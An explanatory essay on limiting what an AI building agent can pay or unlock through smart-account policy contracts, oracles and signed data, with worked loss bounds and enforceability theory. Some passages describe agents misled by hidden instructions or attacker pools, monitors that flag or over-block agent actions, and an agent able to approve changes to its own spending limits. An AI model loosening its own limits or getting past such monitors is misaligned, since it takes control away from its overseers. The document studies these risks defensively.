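A single server can control an action as fully as a smart account can. If the server held the only key to the building's stablecoins and signed only payments that passed its rules, a refused payment could not go through. The gate has this control because nothing else can make the payment, and a blockchain is one of several ways to arrange that.

Checking a limit on a server and checking it in a policy contract on a public blockchain differ in whom the parties have to trust. Whoever runs the server can change the limit, approve a payment and restore the limit before anyone looks. Changing the limit in the contract takes a transaction that anyone can see and no single party can remove from the record. In the lecture slides *Science of Security*, Schneider proposes as a general law of computer security that trust "cannot be created, it can only be relocated". Here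 it moves from the server's operator to the people who wrote the contract, the people who can change it, and the validators.

Schneider also states when copying a computation onto several machines protects it. If up to *t* of them may behave arbitrarily, even maliciously and in collusion, then

2*t* + 1

machines are enough to outvote them, provided that the machines fail independently. By this formula, three could tolerate one bad one. Jan and colleagues' three peers might meet the condition if three separate organizations ran them, but they would add little if one administrator had the passwords to all three. Their network also depended on one ordering service.

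A bug in the contract breaks the condition on any blockchain, because every node runs the same code. If Zellic's auditors had missed the missing running total, thousands of nodes would have agreed on the wrong answer. Running copies on many nodes also does not protect secrecy, as Schneider points out.

The case for a shared ledger is strongest when several parties depend on the same rules and none of them wants another to control those rules. For example, a landlord, a tenant and a security company might all want proof of who changed the door rules before a burglary. A shared ledger would give them a record that none of them could rewrite alone. The record would show only what the contract approved and what the controller reported, so they couldn't tell from it whether the bolt moved.

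One trusted server would be enough if the manager owns the funds, runs the agent, writes the rules and bears any loss. The manager could change the rules in either system, and nobody else needs protection from that. A server is faster, keeps the rules private and can read the building's calendar. Developers also build off-chain policy engines for this purpose. But if the money is already in stablecoins, a smart account saves the manager from having to keep a server running with a key that could empty the account.

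### Who can change the rules

Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check has to cover its rules as well as its code. ERC-4337 assumes that owners will be able to upgrade most smart accounts. Upgrades can fix bugs, but they also let whoever controls them replace every limit in one transaction. The standard's sample code gives administrative requests their own numbered sequence, separate from ordinary payments, but each account's developer decides which key may sign those requests. Jan and colleagues store their safety bounds on the ledger and don't say who may edit them.

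A policy registered under ERC-8196 can't be edited, so the owner changes the rules by registering another. This gives a clear history but makes tightening a limit slightly tricky. The agent names the policy it is acting under, so if the manager registers a stricter policy and forgets to revoke the old one, the agent can keep using the old one until it expires. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the scheme is secure only if nobody else can create a malicious policy. Cronian and Johnson say that the asset's owner defines the policy, but their specification doesn't restrict who can call the function that registers it, so each wallet's developer has to add that restriction.

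The code for changing rules can have bugs too. Cantina (2024) audited Smart Sessions, a session-key module from the company Rhinestone, and reported at least six high-risk problems. One let an attacker get ahead of a pending transaction and add policies to the wrong permission. Another left some of a session's data in the policy modules after the session was removed, though a manager who had cancelled the agent's session might reasonably have assumed that all of it was gone.

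The manager also has to keep the owner's key out of the agent's reach. If the key is in a browser wallet on an office computer, and the agent can operate that browser to order supplies, the agent may be able to approve a change to its own limits. The contract would accept the change because the owner's signature would be valid.

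## Which rules a contract can enforce from the data it holds

Suppose the manager keeps the owner's key safe, and the building agent can spend stablecoins only with a session key. The key may pay approved suppliers only, at most 500 dollars per payment and 1,000 dollars per day, and it stops working after 30 days. A policy contract with these limits takes only a few lines:

```
the manager stores, for the agent's key:
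    allowed    = {cleaning company, electrician, stationer}
    start      = 1 April, 09:00:00
    end        = start + 30 × 86,400 seconds
    spent[day] = 0 for every day

pay(recipient, amount):
    require the agent's key signed this request
    require start ≤ now < end
    require recipient is in allowed
    require amount ≤ 500
    day = floor((now − start) / 86,400)
    require spent[day] + amount ≤ 1,000
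    spent[day] = spent[day] + amount
    require coin.transfer(recipient, amount) succeeds
```

Here `now` is the block's timestamp, and `day` counts 24-hour periods from the start, so day 0 lasts until 09:00 on 2 April. The contract updates the total before it calls the coin, so no code that runs during the transfer can spend against the old total. If the transfer fails, the revert undoes the update too. The account runs these checks during execution, because bundlers don't let validation code read the time.

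On day 0, the agent proposes three payments:

| Proposed payment | Is it right? | Verdict | Day's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars to the cleaning company for March | Yes | Allow | 400 |
| 400 dollars to the cleaning company again, because the agent mistook a reminder for a new invoice | No | Allow | 800 |
| 300 dollars to the electrician for a repair | Yes | Refuse, since 800 + 300 > 1,000 | 800 |

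The contract applied its rules correctly each time but still allowed a mistaken payment and refused a legitimate one. The agent can pay the electrician after nine the next morning, but the second 400 dollars is gone.

### The most that the key can lose

The contract does guarantee a limit on the damage. It adds every payment to one daily total, and no total can exceed 1,000 dollars. The variable `day` is 0 at the start and 29 in the last second before the key expires, so there are exactly 30 totals:

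payments = spent[0] + spent[1] + … + spent[29] ≤ 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 dollars.

The account also cannot pay out coins that it doesn't have. If *B* is the opening balance plus any deposits during the 30 days, then

loss ≤ min(*B*, 30,000).

The limit does not depend on what the agent believes, so it still applies if the agent is confused, a hidden instruction has misled it, or a thief has copied the key. The derivation assumes that the code has no bugs, nobody changes the rules, and the key can call only `pay`. The limit does not include gas fees.

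The days are easy to miscount. If the contract tested `now ≤ end`, the final second would open a 31st period and allow another 1,000 dollars. Counting by calendar day would have the same effect, because a key that runs from 09:00 on 1 April to 09:00 on 1 May touches 31 dates. Buterin's refilling allowance, with a ceiling of 1,000 dollars and a refill of 1,000 per day, would also allow almost 31,000 dollars in total, because the key starts with a full allowance. Even with the correct count, the agent can spend 1,000 dollars just before 09:00 and another 1,000 just after.

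The derivation does not use the 500-dollar limit. The limit halves the damage from a single mistaken payment, but without a running total it would not protect the balance, as the flaw Zellic found in Biconomy's module showed.

Base's *Use Spend Permissions* describes a running total that developers can already use. The account's owner signs a permission that names the account, the spender, the coin, an allowance and the length of the period after which the allowance resets. The start time is inclusive and the end time exclusive, as in the office contract. Base's contract reference, *Spend Permissions*, shows that the contract stores each period's start, end and accumulated spending. The contract has no list of recipients. Its `spend` function transfers the coins to the spender, and the contract cannot control where they go next.

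Each total belongs to one permission. An owner can sign two permissions that are identical except for an arbitrary number called a salt, and the spender then has two allowances. The totals also stay on separate blockchains: Base's software looks up the remaining allowance on the chain where the permission applies. If the building agent had a key with the office limits on each of three accounts, its losses could reach

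min(*B*₁, 30,000) + min(*B*₂, 30,000) + min(*B*₃, 30,000),

or up to 90,000 dollars. Accounts on the same chain could share one total by consulting a common contract before each payment. Contracts on different chains can't read each other's storage, so the manager would have to divide the daily 1,000 dollars among them or have some service carry the totals across.

### Using history, balances and prices

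The office contract uses little of the data available to it. A contract can also keep a record of whom the agent has paid, look up balances and the ownership of other contracts, and read the prices at which coins trade on the blockchain.

A contract that has a payment history can enforce some rules that simple limits leave out. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents in July 2026, though at first customers could only reserve a name. Owners will be able to set an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. Papper writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that an owner can worry less about an agent responsible for 10 dollars than one responsible for 1,000.

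InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* objects that these controls cannot relate one payment to another. One of its examples is a rule requiring approval before the agent's first purchase from a new merchant. A smart contract could enforce this by storing past recipients and requiring the manager's signature for anyone new. Another is a rule against paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. A contract could detect two payments within the hour, but not that both were for printer paper.

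InfoQ also points out that if an agent sends several payments at once, each could pass the allowance check before any of them has reduced the allowance. Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would handle this. The office contract avoids the problem because it checks and updates the total in the same call for each payment.

An attacker may be able to write part of the history that a rule checks, though. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raises this concern about rules that examine an agent's earlier tool calls. On a public blockchain, anyone can send coins to the building's account. If the contract approved every address that had "dealt with the building before", a thief could qualify by sending one cent to that account. The contract should count only payments that it or the manager approved.

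Prices are easier still to influence. Many coins trade through pools, which are contracts that hold reserves of two coins. In a common type, a trader who puts in an amount *a* of the first coin receives, before fees,

*y* × *a* / (*x* + *a*)

of the second, where *x* and *y* are the pool's reserves. Any contract can read *x* and *y*, but anyone can change them by trading first. The price at the time of a check may therefore not be the price at which the agent's trade goes through.

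*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tests a way to deal with such changes. Software outside the blockchain simulates the agent's transaction and works out conditions that the result must meet, such as a minimum balance of each coin. The smart account then carries out the transaction and reverts it if any condition fails. These checks increased gas use by a median of 41,100 units, or 46 percent.

Ghosh wrote 260 test scenarios, 140 of them harmful. In 50 of the harmful ones, the attacker acted between the check and the execution. A version that only simulated the transaction beforehand failed in all 50. When the account enforced the conditions, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. In ten of the 50, the agent paid with a coin whose owner raised the transfer fee after the check. The wallet sent the intended amount, but the supplier would have received only 10 to 70 percent of it. A condition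 on the supplier's balance caught this. The office contract has no such condition, so it depends on the stablecoin not charging a fee.

Running totals can limit losses that build up over many trades. In another ten scenarios, a misled agent made 20 to 30 trades with an attacker's pool and lost about 1.8 percent on each, less than the 3 percent that the policy allowed per trade. No check on a single trade could refuse these without also refusing honest trades at the same cost. A budget of 5,000 dollars for losses in one session held the attacker's gain to between 4,530 and 4,760 dollars in nine of the ten scenarios, compared with as much as 10,800 dollars without protection. In the tenth, the first trade already lost too much. The budget also counted ordinary trading costs as losses, and in a separate test it refused nine of 200 harmless transactions.

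### Safety properties

More data and better code let a contract enforce more rules, but not every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) establishes a limit for monitors that watch one execution of a system and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can base its decision on the steps so far, but not on what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

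Write σ for an execution, which is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. Let ok(σ) mean that σ obeys the policy. Any policy that such a monitor can enforce meets three conditions:

1. A set of executions *S* satisfies the policy if and only if ∀σ ∈ *S*: ok(σ). The policy judges each execution by itself and never compares it with others.
2. For every finite execution τ, ¬ok(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬ok(τσ), where τσ is τ followed by σ. Once an execution has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
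3. ¬ok(σ) ⇒ ∃*i*: ¬ok(σ[..*i*]). Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's monitor halts the system, whereas a policy contract rejects only the transaction and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting the system try a different step does not make any more policies enforceable.

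The daily limit is a safety property. If the agent pays 400, 400 and 300 dollars on one day, the third payment breaks the limit, and no later payment can undo that. "The cleaners eventually do the work that the building has paid for" is not a safety property. However long the manager has waited, the cleaners might still come tomorrow, so the contract can never establish a violation. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce, in which a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except serving the customer, but can't make the seller serve.

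The first condition also rules out policies about what may influence an agent's choice. Suppose the agent must not let flattery in emails affect its choice between two approved electricians. A payment to either is acceptable. Checking whether flattery made the difference would require comparing the agent's choice with the one it would have made if the emails had been plainer, but the ledger records only the actual choice.

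*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with an assistant that schedules meetings. The assistant may reveal which hours are free, but its suggestions must not depend on why the other hours are busy. A violation consists of two runs in which only the hidden reasons differ, yet the assistant makes different suggestions. Either run would be fine alone, so a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations.

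Pandey and colleagues also tested failures that are visible within one run. In 22 of 60 runs, an AI agent took steps that were each permitted but together exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked the steps together eliminated these failures. A contract can do the same for payments by keeping a running total, if all the relevant steps reach it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's analysis to AI agents that use tools. It covers gates that decide, before an irreversible action, whether to allow it, and that block every violation without ever interfering with a compliant agent. These gates can enforce exactly the safety properties that their memory can track, given correct answers to any factual questions in the rules. For example, they can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, and they can enforce a rule against sending private information to an unapproved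 address if something correctly decides what counts as private.

### Holding a payment back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyzes a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later. If a policy requires a confirmation with every payment, the automaton can hold back each payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both.

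This policy isn't a safety property, because a payment alone breaks it and a later confirmation repairs it, which the second condition rules out. Ligatti and colleagues call it a renewal property, meaning that an infinite execution obeys the policy exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. For example, the infinite sequence pay, confirm, pay, confirm and so on obeys the policy after each confirmation.

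A contract can do much the same with money through escrow. It holds the cleaning company's 400 dollars until the manager signs a confirmation. A contract also has some of this power within a single transaction, because it can carry out several steps, inspect the result and revert them all. Ghosh's conditions on final balances work this way. A gate is weaker if it can only allow, block or replace each action as it comes. Ray shows that such a gate can't enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" when payments are irreversible, because it must either release the money too early or block an agent that was about to confirm.

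Holding an action back works only if nobody needs its effect in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that holds back an email until the reply to it arrives. A supplier who ships only after receiving payment would likewise never ship if the contract held the payment until delivery. The contract also can't delay opening the door until it has data on how the courier behaved inside.

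### Actions that a contract can only observe

A monitor can't enforce some safety properties because it can't stop the step that breaks them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides a system's actions into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A policy is enforceable only if every violation can be traced to an action the monitor could have blocked.

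A monitor can enforce some rules about timing but not others. For example, one rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by blocking the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop the clock. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this one, because if nothing arrives, the rule is broken when the time runs out, and the monitor can't stop the clock.

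A policy contract can block transfers from its own account. It can observe deposits, the time and other people's trades in a pool but can't control them, and it can't observe the cleaners or the courier at all. It can therefore stop all payments for 24 hours after the manager reports a problem, but it can't make the cleaners come within seven days of being paid.

Escrow can solve part of this problem. The contract could hold the 400 dollars and let the manager take it back if no confirmation arrives within seven days. The contract can enforce this rule because it restricts only transfers, which the contract can block. The rule protects the money but does not ensure that the offices are cleaned.

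### Two invoices for the same sum

"Never pay a forged invoice" is a safety property, because the violation is complete when the money leaves and the contract can block the payment. But the contract lacks the data to recognize a forgery. Suppose the cleaning company's bookkeeper sends the building an invoice for March. In one case the cleaners did the work, and in the other the bookkeeper made the work up. In both cases the agent believes the invoice and proposes to pay 400 dollars to the company's approved address, and the time, balance and payment history are the same.

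The argument against deciding such cases on the blockchain has three premises:

1. The contract's decision depends only on the transaction *t* and the on-chain state *s*.
2. Two cases with the same *t* and *s* therefore get the same decision.
3. Some of these pairs differ in their off-chain context *c*, so that the action is right in one and wrong in the other.

For the invoices,

correct(*t*, *s*, *c*₁) = true and correct(*t*, *s*, *c*₂) = false,

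while the policy function has a single value for *t* and *s*. If that value is "allow", the contract pays for invented work. If it is "deny", the company doesn't get the money it has earned. No rule, however elaborate, decides both cases correctly.

The first premise follows from how nodes execute contracts. The signature in *t* already identifies the agent's key, and anything an oracle has written to the blockchain is part of *s*. The second premise is true of any function. The third depends on finding suitable pairs, and not every forgery produces one. If an outsider sent a false invoice with different bank details, the two proposals would name different recipients, and the contract could use the allowlist to reject the forged one.

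In Ghosh's tests, the policy refused a fake bridge (a bridge is a service that moves coins to another blockchain) because the wallet would send coins and get nothing back immediately. It would refuse a real bridge for the same reason. The two bridges still aren't a suitable pair, because they have different addresses and the manager could put the real one on a list. The protection would then depend on how good the list was.

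A skeptic might object that no two payments are exactly alike, since at least the timestamp will differ. That is true, but a difference helps only if it has some connection with forgery. Ray treats this as a statistical problem. For any information available before the decision, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no rule that uses the same information can do better. If the on-chain data follow the same pattern for genuine and forged invoices, a contract may as well refuse at random. When it refuses a fraction *r* of them, it blocks *r* of the genuine invoices and misses 1 − *r* of the forged ones, so

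false-block rate + miss rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1.

A rule about timing could reduce this sum if forged invoices tended to come soon after another payment to the same company. The sum would fall to zero only if the data completely separated forged invoices from genuine ones. Ray's calculation also assumes that a refusal doesn't change later proposals, but a dishonest bookkeeper would probably learn to wait.

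Moving the check off the blockchain doesn't help if the check is still based only on the call. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a separate permission server for agents and acknowledges that the server allows any call to a permitted tool with permitted arguments, regardless of the intent behind the request.

There are three ways to respond to the argument. Someone can import the missing facts, such as a record of the cleaners' visit, so that the state differs between the two cases. The contract can require evidence of what the user intended, such as a signed order for the work. Or it can refuse both payments or pass both to someone who knows more. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) favors enforcing spending caps and approved recipients close to the wallet, but judging whether a recipient is appropriate off the blockchain.

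### The cost of refusing both

Refusing both payments outright stops the forged one but also blocks the genuine one. *PACE* (2026) proves a related result for tool-using agents. If a gate judges a safe case and an unsafe case the same way, and must never let the unsafe one through, it has to restrict both. Schneider had already noted that a stricter policy also enforces a weaker safety property, so a contract that refused everything would satisfy every limit in the office, but it would make no payments.

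Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how common the forgeries are. Let *q* be the share of these invoices that are forged, *L* the loss from paying a forged one and *h* the cost of refusing a genuine one. Refusing them all is cheaper than paying them all if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*h*, or *q* > *h* / (*L* + *h*).

If paying a forged invoice loses 400 dollars and refusing a genuine one costs, say, 20 dollars in late fees and staff time, refusing saves money only when more than 20/420, or about 4.8 percent, of invoices are forged. If one in a hundred is forged, refusing a hundred invoices would cost the manager 1,980 dollars and save 400. If one in ten is forged, refusing a hundred would cost 1,800 dollars and save 4,000, though the manager would then have to pay the genuine ones by hand.

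Experiments with AI agents have found substantial drawbacks. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined AgentWatcher, a monitor that flags suspicious tool calls. When outside text agreed with the user's request, the monitor flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, the monitor flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test with 200 inputs, the defense reduced successful attacks from 16 percent to zero, but it also reduced utility, the measure of useful work, from 60 to 28 percent.

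Simple limits also block useful work. In Ghosh's tests, a static allowlist prevented 71 percent of the attacks and refused 20 of 120 harmless transactions. *APEX* (2026) tested a spending policy for agents that buy access to online services. The policy cut spending by 27.3 percent, or 150 dollars, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded, because it blocked those that went over budget. We can't tell from the saving how many of the blocked purchases would have been worth their price.

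In these calculations, a refusal is at worst a missed opportunity. That is reasonable for most payments, because the money stays in the account, but less reasonable for the side door. If the contract can't distinguish a courier from an intruder and refuses both, the building gets no deliveries through that door. If it keeps out a paramedic, someone could die.

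## Bringing outside facts to the contract: oracles and signed data

The contract could tell the cleaning company's two invoices apart if it had a record of whether the cleaners came in March. Suppose the building has a badge reader at the staff entrance, and an oracle writes each company's monthly visits to the blockchain. The manager then adds one line to the policy contract:

```
require visits[cleaning company][March] ≥ 4
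```

If the reader logged four visits in the honest case and none in the case where the work was invented, the on-chain states now differ, and the contract pays only for the real work.

The rule depends on the number in `visits`, which the blockchain's nodes can't check because they have no information about who came through the staff entrance. An oracle can put arbitrary data on the ledger without the network agreeing that the data are right, which Caldarelli (2022) calls a privilege in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*. The difficulty of getting trustworthy real-world data onto a blockchain is known as the oracle problem.

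Pasdar, Dong and Lee (2021), in *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns*, distinguish the authenticity, integrity and truthfulness of such data. For a contract that acts on the data later, time matters too, which makes four questions:

- **Source:** who sent the data?
- **Integrity:** did anyone alter it on the way?
- **Truth:** was it true when the source recorded it?
- **Freshness:** is it still true when the contract uses it?

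Cryptography is good at establishing where data came from and whether it has been altered, but much less good at establishing whether it is true. In an example from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an oracle can ensure that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

### A single signed feed

In the simplest design, the badge system signs a message containing the company's name, the month, the number of visits and the time. Someone submits the message to the blockchain, and the contract verifies the signature against a public key that the manager stored earlier. If anyone changes the number on the way, the signature no longer matches.

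Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, uses academic records to show what a signature proves. MIT signs the records it puts on the Bitcoin blockchain. A fraudster can upload a false MIT certificate but can't sign it with MIT's key. But MIT's signature doesn't prove that the graduate passed the exams. People believe the certificate because a famous university has little reason to issue false ones.

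The badge system's signature is less trustworthy, because whoever administers the system could enter four visits that never happened. Relying on a single source also means an attacker has to compromise only one system.

### Several reporters and a median

For facts that many parties can observe, a contract can collect several reports and use the middle one. Suppose the building agent pays some suppliers in ether, and the manager wants to cap each payment at 500 dollars. The contract needs the price of ether to convert the cap. Five reporters submit these prices in dollars:

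250, 2,498, 2,500, 2,501, 2,503

The first reporter is dishonest. A low price would help a thief, because at 250 dollars the cap would be 2 ether, worth about 5,000 dollars at the true price. The mean of the reports is about 2,050 dollars, so using it would let one false report raise the cap by more than a fifth. The median is 2,500 dollars, which gives the correct cap of 0.2 ether.

Schneider's rule for copied computations also applies here. If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 reports are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. Oracle committees often make a stricter assumption, such as Allen and colleagues' example that fewer than one third of members are dishonest.

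Like Schneider's machines, the reporters must fail independently. Five reporters who copy one exchange's price will all repeat its mistake. If reporters are anonymous, one person can pose as several (a Sybil attack).

A contract can also average a price over time, so that a brief manipulation has little effect. If ether trades at 2,500 dollars for 59 minutes and an attacker pushes it down to 250 for one, the hourly average is

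(59 × 2,500 + 1 × 250) / 60 = 2,462.50 dollars.

But if the market really collapsed to 250 dollars, the average would still be 2,462.50 dollars a minute later. As Caldarelli notes, an outlier is not necessarily wrong. Averaging makes the price harder to manipulate but slower to reflect real changes.

### Proving what a website showed

Many useful facts are on web pages whose owners don't sign data for blockchains. For example, the cleaning company might list completed visits in a customer portal that the manager has to log in to see. A screenshot of the list would be easy to fake. The encrypted connection doesn't directly prove what the page said, because TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, gives the browser and the server a shared key. This prevents outsiders from forging the server's messages, but the browser's owner can use the key to forge them.

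Allen and colleagues describe three ways around this, all of which are in use. One is to fetch the page inside secure hardware, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. In a system called Town Crier, it works like this:

1. The user sends the hardware a web address, encrypted login details and a statement to check, such as "the portal lists at least four visits in March".
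2. The program inside the hardware logs in, fetches the page and evaluates the statement.
3. It returns the answer with an attestation, signed by the hardware, that this program produced it.

The contract receives only the answer, so the rest of the portal stays private. But the manager has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Processor bugs are also a risk, since one called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone.

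DECO, another system, needs no secure hardware. The user and an oracle node set up the TLS connection jointly, so that neither has the whole key. The user requests the page, commits to the encrypted reply, and then proves that the reply satisfies the statement, using a zero-knowledge proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The user and the oracle node must be independent. If the building agent's operator ran both, it would have the whole key and could forge the reply.

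In DECO's proxy mode, the user's traffic passes through the oracle node, which receives the encrypted reply directly. This avoids the resource-intensive joint setup but is vulnerable to attackers who can reroute internet traffic. Allen and colleagues recommend the joint setup when the stakes are high.

These methods can prove what the portal showed, but the cleaning company enters the records in it. If the bookkeeper who invented the invoice can also enter four visits there, the contract will receive valid proof that the portal listed them, even though they never happened.

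### Claims that stand unless someone disputes them

An "optimistic" oracle accepts a claim unless someone objects. UMA runs the best-known one, which settles bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of real events. Its process, as described by Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, is as follows:

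1. Someone submits a claim and posts a bond.
2. A challenge period begins, lasting from two hours to two days.
3. If nobody disputes the claim, the contract treats it as true.
4. If somebody does, holders of UMA's token vote on the answer, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Voters who get it wrong lose money.

This design addresses whether a claim is true more directly than a signature does, because anyone with better information can dispute the claim. People dispute only about 1.5 percent of claims, but the lack of a dispute is good evidence only if someone who knows the facts is watching and has a reason to object.

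Suppose a challenger gains *r* dollars by winning a dispute, loses *b* by losing it and spends *k* on checking the claim. If *p* is the chance of winning, disputing pays when

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*b* − *k* > 0.

With *r* = *b* = 100 and *k* = 20, *p* must be above 60 percent. A stranger doesn't know whether the cleaners came to this building in March, so they would not challenge the claim. The manager might know, but would then have to review every claim during the challenge period.

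*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) also points out that a few large token holders could decide a vote if most others don't take part.

| Design | Source | Integrity | Truth | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single signed feed | Yes, while the key is safe | Yes | Depends on the signer | Shows the stated time |
| Several reporters, median | Yes, for each reporter | Yes, if most are honest | Corrects errors that reporters don't share | Depends on how often they report |
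| Secure hardware | Identifies the website | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Depends on the website | Can show when it fetched the page |
| Proof of a web session | Identifies the website | Yes, if user and oracle don't collude | Depends on the website | Can show when the session took place |
| Claim unless disputed | Identifies who posted the bond | Open to challenge | Depends on informed challengers and voters | Poor, since the answer takes hours or days |

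### What a hash of an observation proves

Storing photographs or long sensor logs on a blockchain is expensive, so designers often store a hash instead, which is a short string computed from the record. The same record always gives the same hash, and finding a different record with that hash is practically impossible.

Jan and colleagues used hashes this way. Their software calls `log_observation(id, hash, metadata)` to record an observation's hash on the ledger, and a proposed action includes the hash in a field called `ObsHash`.

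Suppose the observation behind a restocking order is "shelf 4: 0 boxes". If someone later changes the stored record to "40 boxes", its hash won't match the one on the ledger, so an auditor can tell which record the agent cited. Jan and colleagues compared the hashes on the ledger with the raw inputs and found that they matched, which is evidence that nobody altered the records after the system hashed them.

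The contract can't recover the number 0 from the hash, so it can't check whether the order makes sense for an empty shelf. Someone would have to submit the record itself. The contract could then hash the record, compare the result with the stored hash and read the number, but a match wouldn't show that the number is accurate.

A hash also gives only a latest possible date. The record must have existed when the hash entered the ledger, but the observation could be much older. If the auditor's copy of the record disappears, it can't be recovered from the hash. A hash can also reveal a very short record. If the only possible records are "empty" and "occupied", anyone can hash both words and see which matches, so designers add a random number to the record before hashing it.

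The U.S. Department of Commerce put a hash of a quarterly GDP release on nine blockchains and, in some cases, the headline growth figure as well. The Block's *US government begins distributing key macroeconomic data on public blockchains* (2025) dates the launch to August 28, 2025. A contract can use the growth figure in a calculation, and a reader can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the release is the official one. The published figure of 3.3 percent was a revised estimate. Statisticians may revise such estimates again, so a contract could use a figure that is authentic but out of date.

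### Twelve seconds at the storeroom door

Growth figures change over months, but a room can go from empty to occupied in a second. Suppose the building agent locks the storeroom each evening, and the policy contract requires a signed sensor reading that the room is empty. Because transactions take time to get into a block, the contract accepts readings up to 30 seconds old:

```
require the storeroom sensor signed this reading
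require reading.status = "empty"
require now − reading.time ≤ 30
```

One evening, the following happens:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | The sensor signs "empty", and the agent submits it with a request to lock the door |
| 18:00:08 | An employee walks in to fetch some paper |
| 18:00:12 | A validator includes the request in a block, and the contract approves it |
| 18:00:14 | The lock controller sees the approval and locks the door |

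The reading came from the right sensor, nobody altered it, and it was true at 18:00:00. The contract applied its rule correctly, but the employee is locked in.

If people enter the storeroom at random, six times an hour on average, the chance that at least one enters during those 14 seconds is

1 − e^(−6 × 14/3,600) ≈ 2.3 percent.

If the reading were 30 seconds old at approval and the controller took another two seconds, the figure would be about 5.2 percent. Lowering the limit to 10 seconds would have prevented this accident, but the contract would also refuse every request that waits 12 seconds for a block, including those for rooms that stay empty.

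Another problem is that the agent chooses which readings to submit and when. It could hold back an "empty" reading for almost 30 seconds, or leave out a newer "occupied" one. The sensor could avoid this by numbering its readings and sending them directly to the blockchain, with the contract using only the latest. That would not remove the wait for a block, though.

The lock controller can largely solve the problem by checking the sensor again just before it moves the bolt. The contract's approval then means that the agent may lock the door if the room is still empty. The last and most important check happens off the blockchain, in a controller the building has to trust anyway.

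### Which facts import well

The price of ether is well suited to an oracle because it is a number that many independent parties can observe, and a contract can specify which markets and time period to use. The price changes quickly, but a payment cap can tolerate a small error from a slightly outdated price.

A delivery scan is also fairly well suited to being brought into a contract. The delivery company can sign a message with the parcel's number, the address and the time, and a completed scan doesn't become untrue later. The company usually has no stake in whether the stationer's invoice gets paid. But the scan doesn't show what is in the box. Caldarelli's 2022 paper stresses that no secure link exists between a physical object and a blockchain entry, and that people can manipulate QR codes, tags and holograms.

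The same paper describes an Italian dairy cooperative that wanted to protect its cheese from counterfeiters. It put production data on a blockchain and a QR code on each product. Customers had no special reason to believe the data, because the dairy controlled them and was unlikely to publish anything embarrassing. The project therefore used the blockchain to preserve the records but relied on an outside certifier for their credibility. It registered only cheese that this authority had certified under Italy's protected-origin scheme, and an outside consultant selected and uploaded the data.

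An invoice's honesty is much harder to bring into the contract. The badge reader can count visits, but four people could have badged in and cleaned nothing. A fuller check might add photographs, a signed work order and a price comparison, and each would need its own trustworthy source. The bookkeeper and the cleaners know the most about the work, but they also gain if the contract pays.

People can disagree about a fact that depends on the meaning of a word even when they all see the same evidence. Wen and colleagues describe a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. They had traded more than 200 million dollars in this market. Both "yes" and "no" drew disputes, and UMA's voters settled on "no", which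 angered many traders.

Similarly, whether a visitor is welcome depends on what the manager wants. An oracle could report the name on a courier's badge or a calendar entry. If the manager has just cancelled the meeting by phone, the calendar will be wrong until somebody updates it.

### AI systems as oracles

Language models can read invoices, inspection reports and news articles, so they could extract facts from them for a contract to use. Prediction markets are a good test of this ability because their questions are written in ordinary language and eventually get an official answer.

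Kota tested three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 settled questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources published no later than one day after the question was settled. Each model received the same sources and returned a yes or no, a confidence score and its reasoning. In one arrangement, the models voted independently. In the other, each model read the others' arguments and could change its answer before the final vote.

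| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Independent majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

If three models were each right 82 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 91 percent of the time. The actual gain was tiny because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time. So with three AI reporters, the median rule can give much less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent.

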